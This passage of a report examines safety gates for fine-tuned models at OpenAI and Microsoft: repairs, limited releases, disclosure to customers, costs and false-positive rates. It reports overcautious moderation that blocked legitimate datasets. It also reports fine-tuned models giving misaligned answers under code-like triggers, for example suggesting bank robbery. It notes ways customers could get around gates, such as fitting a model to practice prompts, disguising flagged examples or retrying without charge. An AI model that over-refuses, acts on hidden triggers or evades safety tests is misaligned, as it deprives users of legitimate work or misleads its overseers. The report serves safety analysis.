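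A rate of 0.41% is low compared with the 25.0% for the mixture with 90% insecure code, so the harmless training probably removed most of the conditional misalignment too. But some remained, and the researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 harmless examples, and when they used Alpaca data for the repair. As in the mixing experiments, other reminders of code brought out misaligned answers.

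A provider could easily miss a fault this rare even with the right prompts. In 800 answers to code-like questions, it would expect about three misaligned ones. If the plain questions produced none, it would need at least five misaligned answers to the code-like questions for a statistically significant difference, and it would have only about a 23% chance of getting that many. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,200 answers to each version of the questions.

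### Testing a repaired model

A repaired model needs tests beyond the one it failed, because the fault may remain under other conditions and the repair may have caused new problems. The provider should run:

- the failed test again, with fresh prompts
- harmless requests that look harmful, to check for needless refusals
- the customer's own task
- data-derived test prompts from every file used to train the model, including examples that the customer has since deleted

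Deleting examples from the training data does not remove their effect on the failed model's weights, so they can still influence a new model trained from it. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned. A provider that sends a job back should require the customer to start again from the original model. This means paying for the whole training run again, but it is safer than trying to train the fault away.

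Each repaired or retrained version is also a new attempt at the release test, with another chance of passing by luck.

### Releasing a model with limits

A provider may be able to release a flawed model if its own software prevents the harm. Suppose a model that sorts support tickets has stopped refusing harmful requests. If the software lets the model return only one of the customer's 12 category names, it can't give anyone instructions for making malware. A contract clause forbidding other uses would be much weaker protection.

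A provider can also apply a repair only to suspicious requests. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small LoRA adapter on 100 safety examples to restore refusals. For each request, the software compares the model's internal state with its states for known harmful and harmless prompts. It switches the adapter on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones.

The repair was tested on a Llama 3.1 model that had been trained to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 10% of the training data. The share of unsafe answers fell from 11.4% to zero, and accuracy stayed at 92.4% because ordinary requests still went to the unrepaired model.

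This design works poorly when a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. A request for a cod recipe or a drug recommendation doesn't look harmful, so the software would probably leave the adapter off and let the unrepaired model answer. The provider also has to keep control of the weights, since a customer who downloaded them could run the model without the adapter.

### How much to tell the customer

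OpenAI and Microsoft both disclose the names of the failed categories, which are most useful when the category matches the fault. If a model fails on self-harm, for example, an honest customer can look for careless answers on that subject and correct them.

A category name can also mislead the customer. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. A customer whose model failed for this reason might see "illicit", search the training file for crime and find only advice about cars. Adding refusals of illicit requests might then get the model through the test while leaving the bad advice in the file and some conditional misalignment in the model.

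The provider can tell the customer, without revealing its test prompts, whether the model's answers were harmful or merely incoherent and whether the original model had the same fault. It can also point to the suspicious part of the training file, which is often what an honest customer most needs to know. But a malicious customer would learn which examples the provider noticed and could disguise them better next time, so it makes sense to point them out only when the problem looks accidental.

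The test prompts have to stay secret, and giving customers exact scores is risky too. A customer who saw the failure rate fall from 7.4% to 6.1% would know that the last change had helped, even though the model still failed. Explaining the repair in detail carries a similar risk, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing how SafeLoRA works may help attackers get around it.

One compromise is to give customers practice prompts similar to those in the release test but not used in it. An honest customer could then reproduce the fault and check a correction. Someone who trained the model to refuse only the practice prompts would still have to pass a test with different ones.

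## What the checks cost providers and customers

A release gate uses the provider's computers and staff. It can also delay customers, cost them money and block a model they had planned to use. The amount of computing is the easiest of these effects to estimate.

### Computing

Egler and colleagues paid about $1 for a simple audit by Claude Sonnet 4, which took about 24 turns over several minutes. Their fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average through OpenAI's service, so the audit added less than 1%. The simple audit used only the training data and questions, and it caught 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The version with all the tools caught 56.2% but takes longer and costs more, though the researchers don't say how much. Running ten simple audits followed by a reviewing agent would cost more than $10 per job.

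The cost of other tests can be estimated from the list prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, while the original costs $2 and $8. The estimates here assume that each request has 100 tokens and each answer 400, and that the original GPT-4.1 judges every answer, using 1,000 input tokens and 10 output tokens each time.

| Test | Answers | Cost |
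|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful requests to both models | 1,000 | $6 |
| Data-derived prompts for 20 features, full comparison | 64,000 | $405 |
| The same 20 features, with a first round of screening that selects one | 6,400 | $43 |

Batch processing would roughly halve these figures, and a provider's own costs are presumably below its list prices. Even so, a full comparison for every feature would cost more than the average job in Egler and colleagues' study. Screening first would reduce the cost to about a third of what that job costs.

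A test costs the same however small the training job is. Training on fifty 300-token examples for three epochs uses 45,000 tokens, which costs about $1.13 at OpenAI's training price for GPT-4.1. The basic $6 test costs about five times as much. A provider can't safely exempt small jobs, because Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples for less than $0.20. The provider therefore has to spread the cost of testing over all its customers or charge a minimum price per job.

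Testing also takes time. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* describes a six-hour job in which the customer pays $400 for four hours of training. Safety checks on the dataset take 20 minutes and tests of the finished model take 30, and OpenAI charges for neither. At the training rate of $100 an hour, those 50 minutes would cost about $83, though the checks may need less hardware than training.

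Microsoft's private workspaces are an added expense, because the company needs testing capacity in each geography where it offers the service. Microsoft doesn't say what this costs.

### Who pays for a failed run

Microsoft does not charge for a training run if either the data or the finished model fails its safety evaluation. According to OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI charges when a run completes, fails, or is paused or cancelled, but not for training lost through its own errors. In one example, a job trains for three hours and then crashes, and OpenAI bills only the two hours saved in a checkpoint. The guide doesn't say whether OpenAI charges when training succeeds but the model then fails the safety test.

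One customer's experience suggests that OpenAI doesn't charge for runs it blocks. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 reported that OpenAI had blocked a $500 run for "harassment". The customer said the training data were for a specialised programming language and contained nothing negative. OpenAI's automated support replied that OpenAI had never taken the money because the job had failed. The customer had ignored several earlier blocks because those runs cost only about $5 each.

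Unbilled training can cost a provider as much as testing does. If one job in 100 fails and the average job is worth $120, the provider gives up $1.20 for every job submitted, slightly more than the price of a simple audit. This loss gives the provider a financial reason to avoid false alarms and stop bad runs early. But not billing for failed jobs also lets someone keep trying to get a harmful model past the checks without paying for the failures.

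Customers pay for some tests they run themselves. Microsoft bills safety evaluations by the token, according to its *Observability in Foundry Control Plane pricing overview*. In a forum thread started by noirot (2025), a customer complained of paying 23 euros per million tokens instead of the expected 3 because Microsoft's testing page had been running safety evaluations in the background. If the extra 20 euros is the price of evaluation, checking 500 exchanges of 500 tokens each would cost 5 euros. A single test at that price is cheap, but a customer who leaves the feature on all day would face a large bill.

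### When the test itself breaks

Customers of both companies have complained in public forums about blocked jobs. Their posts rarely include the training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a block was a mistake. The posts also can't show how often blocks happen, because customers whose models pass have little reason to post.

Some jobs failed because the safety test stopped working. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer posted the log of a job from February 2026. Training took 47 minutes. OpenAI's evaluation then hit an internal error and failed on all three attempts, the last of which began 41 minutes after the first. Several other customers described the same problem with unrelated datasets. A later thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, reports three more failures on two models.

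A similar fault may explain why one customer's dataset passed OpenAI's tests and later failed them. The customer, who described the problem in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* in October 2025, was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses and had kept the same random seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and that customers might have to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where customers were getting error messages from the evaluation itself. The reply doesn't give a cause, but its use in both threads makes a broken test seem more likely than chance variation between training runs. A customer who asked for a release note got no further details, and another reported that the error was still happening.

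Blocking a model when its test can't finish is the safe choice, but one fault can then stop many customers at once. The provider can limit the damage by keeping the trained model and repeating only the test. In both logs that customers posted, the model already existed when the evaluation began, so there was no technical need to retrain it. The provider should also tell customers plainly that the test broke, because otherwise they may waste days looking for faults in their data. Several customers in the February thread had tried completely different datasets before concluding that their data weren't the problem.

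### Blocked customers

Few of the public complaints are clearly about a finished model that failed a working test. One is *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*. The customer had tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble, then used the same examples in preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The data passed the check before training, but OpenAI blocked the trained model. The customer thought this was an error, but the block may have been correct, since data that pass a scan can still produce an unsafe model.

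Most of the other complaints concern the scan of the training file, but they are still relevant to a release gate because they show what kinds of legitimate work automatic checks can flag. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher training a model to classify political speech could not use data with crude language, and a public dataset of political tweets also failed. Another customer found it almost impossible to train a model on content moderation examples, which have to include material that moderators remove. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer described a block on a therapy assistant. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Azure had rejected data containing film and television dialogue as violent.

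Customers in security and biology could have similar problems with a test of the finished model, because Egler and colleagues' auditor gave fairly high scores to harmless jobs in both fields.

Customers who don't know why a file failed can lose a lot of work. Cohen removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but the file failed again, and the error message left the list of harmful lines blank. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one OpenAI customer reports removing 17 flagged examples out of 900 without success, and another reports having to cut a dataset from 120 examples to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. A model trained on an eighth of the data may be much less useful, and the customer can't know whether the 105 removed examples contained anything dangerous.

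The file scan can also make it harder for customers to fix an unsafe model. Someone replying in the February thread warned that OpenAI might reject a file containing refusals of bad requests, even though such examples teach the model to refuse. If this is right, a customer who adds safety examples after failing the release test could fail the scan. A provider can avoid this by supplying approved safety examples itself and mixing them in after the scan.

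Appeals are slow, judging by these posts. One customer had waited almost three weeks for an answer from OpenAI, and another had waited a month. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appeared to work for OpenAI wished for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not". The same person described a trust tier in which OpenAI reviews its partners' planned uses, and said customers could not pay to join it. Such a tier avoids repeated reviews of the same customer, but it can't replace testing, because a trusted customer's harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals.

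Handling appeals well also costs money. Microsoft logs only the verdict, so its staff would probably have to rerun the evaluation to investigate a complaint.

### How many flagged jobs are harmful

Even an accurate test will flag mostly harmless jobs if harmful ones are rare enough. Let *π* be the share of jobs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of flagged jobs that are really harmful is

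$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 50 are harmful. These numbers are invented, because no provider publishes real ones. Egler and colleagues' best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is 56.2%. At those rates, a check would flag about 28 of the harmful jobs and miss the other 22. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,950 harmless jobs, so only 28 of the 128 flagged jobs, or 22%, would be harmful.

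The result depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are:

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 50 | 28 | 100 | 22% |
| 500 | 281 | 95 | 75% |

The false positive rate matters just as much, but it is very uncertain because Egler and colleagues tested only five harmless jobs. In the example with 50 harmful jobs, if the false positive rate were 2%, only about 12% of flagged jobs would be harmful.

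In the same example, simple audits of all 10,000 jobs at $1 each would cost $10,000 and catch about 10 harmful jobs, or $1,000 for each one caught. If an audit with all the tools cost $5 (also an invented figure), the total would be $50,000 for 28 harmful jobs, or about $1,800 each. The 18 extra jobs would cost about $2,200 each to catch, which is modest if each of those models could do serious harm.

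A provider could save money by running a simple audit on every job and a full audit only on the jobs flagged as suspicious. At a 5% false positive rate, the simple audit flags about 20 harmful jobs and 498 harmless ones. Full audits of those 518 would bring the total cost to about $12,600, a quarter of the cost of fully auditing every job. But the provider could then catch at most 20 of the 50 harmful jobs, because the other 30 would never get a full audit.

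### What a second review changes

Instead of blocking all 128 flagged jobs, the provider can have staff review them. Assume each review takes two hours at $75 an hour, and reviewers clear 90% of the harmless jobs and mistakenly clear 10% of the harmful ones. The table compares this with blocking every flagged job and with using a more sensitive audit that has a 5% false positive rate and a 60.1% detection rate.

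| Procedure | Harmful jobs blocked | Harmless jobs blocked | Share of blocks that are right | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% setting, no review | 28 | 100 | 22% | None |
| 1% setting, with review | 25 | 10 | 71% | $19,200 |
| 5% setting, with review | 27 | 50 | 35% | $79,200 |

Review at the 1% setting keeps 90 honest customers from being blocked but lets three additional harmful models through. If the provider doesn't bill for blocked runs, the 93 jobs that reviewers clear bring in $11,160 at $120 each, which covers more than half the cost of the reviews.

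The 5% setting looks much worse than the 1% setting. It stops two more harmful jobs, but it costs an extra $60,000 in staff time and blocks 40 more honest customers. The provider would probably do more good by spending that money on improving the audit.

These figures assume that reviewers form their own view of each job. A reviewer who reads only the auditor's report may repeat its mistakes. Review also can't find harmful jobs that the audit missed. Review mainly benefits honest customers, although the 128 who are flagged have to wait for it.

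### How strict should the gate be?

A gate can be reasonably strict even if few of its flags are correct. In the example without review, the provider blocks 100 harmless jobs to stop 28 harmful ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a harmful model does, on average, at least 3.6 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. If a wrongly blocked customer loses $600 in work and delay, the gate is worthwhile when a harmful model would do an average of at least about $2,100 in damage.

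Tightening the gate from the 1% to the 5% setting without review would block about 400 more harmless jobs and only two more harmful ones. For that to be worthwhile, each harmful model would have to do at least about 200 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

Supporters of strict checks can argue that a single harmful model that passes them may do very large damage. A customer can release the model to thousands of people, or use it repeatedly to get help with a serious crime. The provider may not learn of the harm until much later, if at all, while a wrongly blocked customer usually complains at once.

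Customers also can't be expected to protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI has argued against regulating models such as GPT-3.5 as high-risk when their providers take reasonable steps to limit misuse. That argument is much weaker for a tuned model if nobody has checked that its safeguards still work.

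One argument for lighter testing before release is that malicious customers are rare. If only five jobs in 10,000 are harmful, the same audit blocks about 36 honest customers for each harmful job it stops. Filters on live traffic can catch some of the harm later, and they have an advantage over a release test because they can check the answer a model gives when a user supplies a hidden trigger. But filters can miss harmful answers written in code, and they are unlikely to detect bad medical advice that reads like good advice.

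A strict release test may also drive customers away. Tessl (2026), a software company, points out that teams can still fine-tune open models themselves, and that Google's and Anthropic's models remain available for managed fine-tuning. A customer who switches to a downloaded model avoids both the release test and the provider's live filters. If that customer is malicious, blocking the hosted model prevents only the harm it could have done beyond what the downloaded model can do. Some customers in the forums threatened to stop using OpenAI's service, but there is no good evidence on how many blocked customers leave or where they go.

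Much of this dispute depends on whether the gate is meant to catch malicious jobs, which may be rare, or accidental damage, which probably isn't. Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in more than half of Cao and colleagues' models. Their datasets weren't a sample of real customers' jobs, so the true share could be much lower. If it were even 10%, a test for weakened refusals would flag many models, most of them correctly. Permanently blocking all those models would be hard to defend when a repair or a few safety examples might fix them.

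A provider can therefore be strict about which models it releases without being harsh to the customers who trained them. The figures above support testing every model, withholding any that fail, and offering a repair when the damage looks accidental. Staff review is most useful before a lasting block or any action against the customer's account. Microsoft already lets customers revise their data or intended use and resubmit the job.

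OpenAI accepts some false alarms in another product, the Playground, where customers try out models. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that the moderation system there may flag safe text because this reduces the risk of missing harmful text. A false alarm in the Playground produces a warning that the user can report with one click. The same error in a release gate can waste weeks of a customer's work, so the gate needs a lower false positive rate or a much better appeals process.

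### Figures that providers don't publish

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to publish the figures that would replace the invented ones:

- how many fine-tuning jobs it receives, and what share fail the file scan or the release test
- how many of the failures come from a broken test
- how many blocks it reverses on appeal, and how long an appeal takes
- how much it spends on testing, review and unbilled training
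- how many released models it later finds to be harmful

Some of these numbers would be easy to collect. A provider knows how many jobs it blocked, how many appeals succeeded and how long they took. The share of harmful jobs is harder to measure, because the provider would have to investigate a random sample of the models that passed as well as those it flagged. In the example, a sample of 300 passing jobs would have only about a 49% chance of containing any of the 22 missed harmful jobs.

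Publishing totals would do little to help attackers, and OpenAI will have even less reason to withhold its own once it stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.
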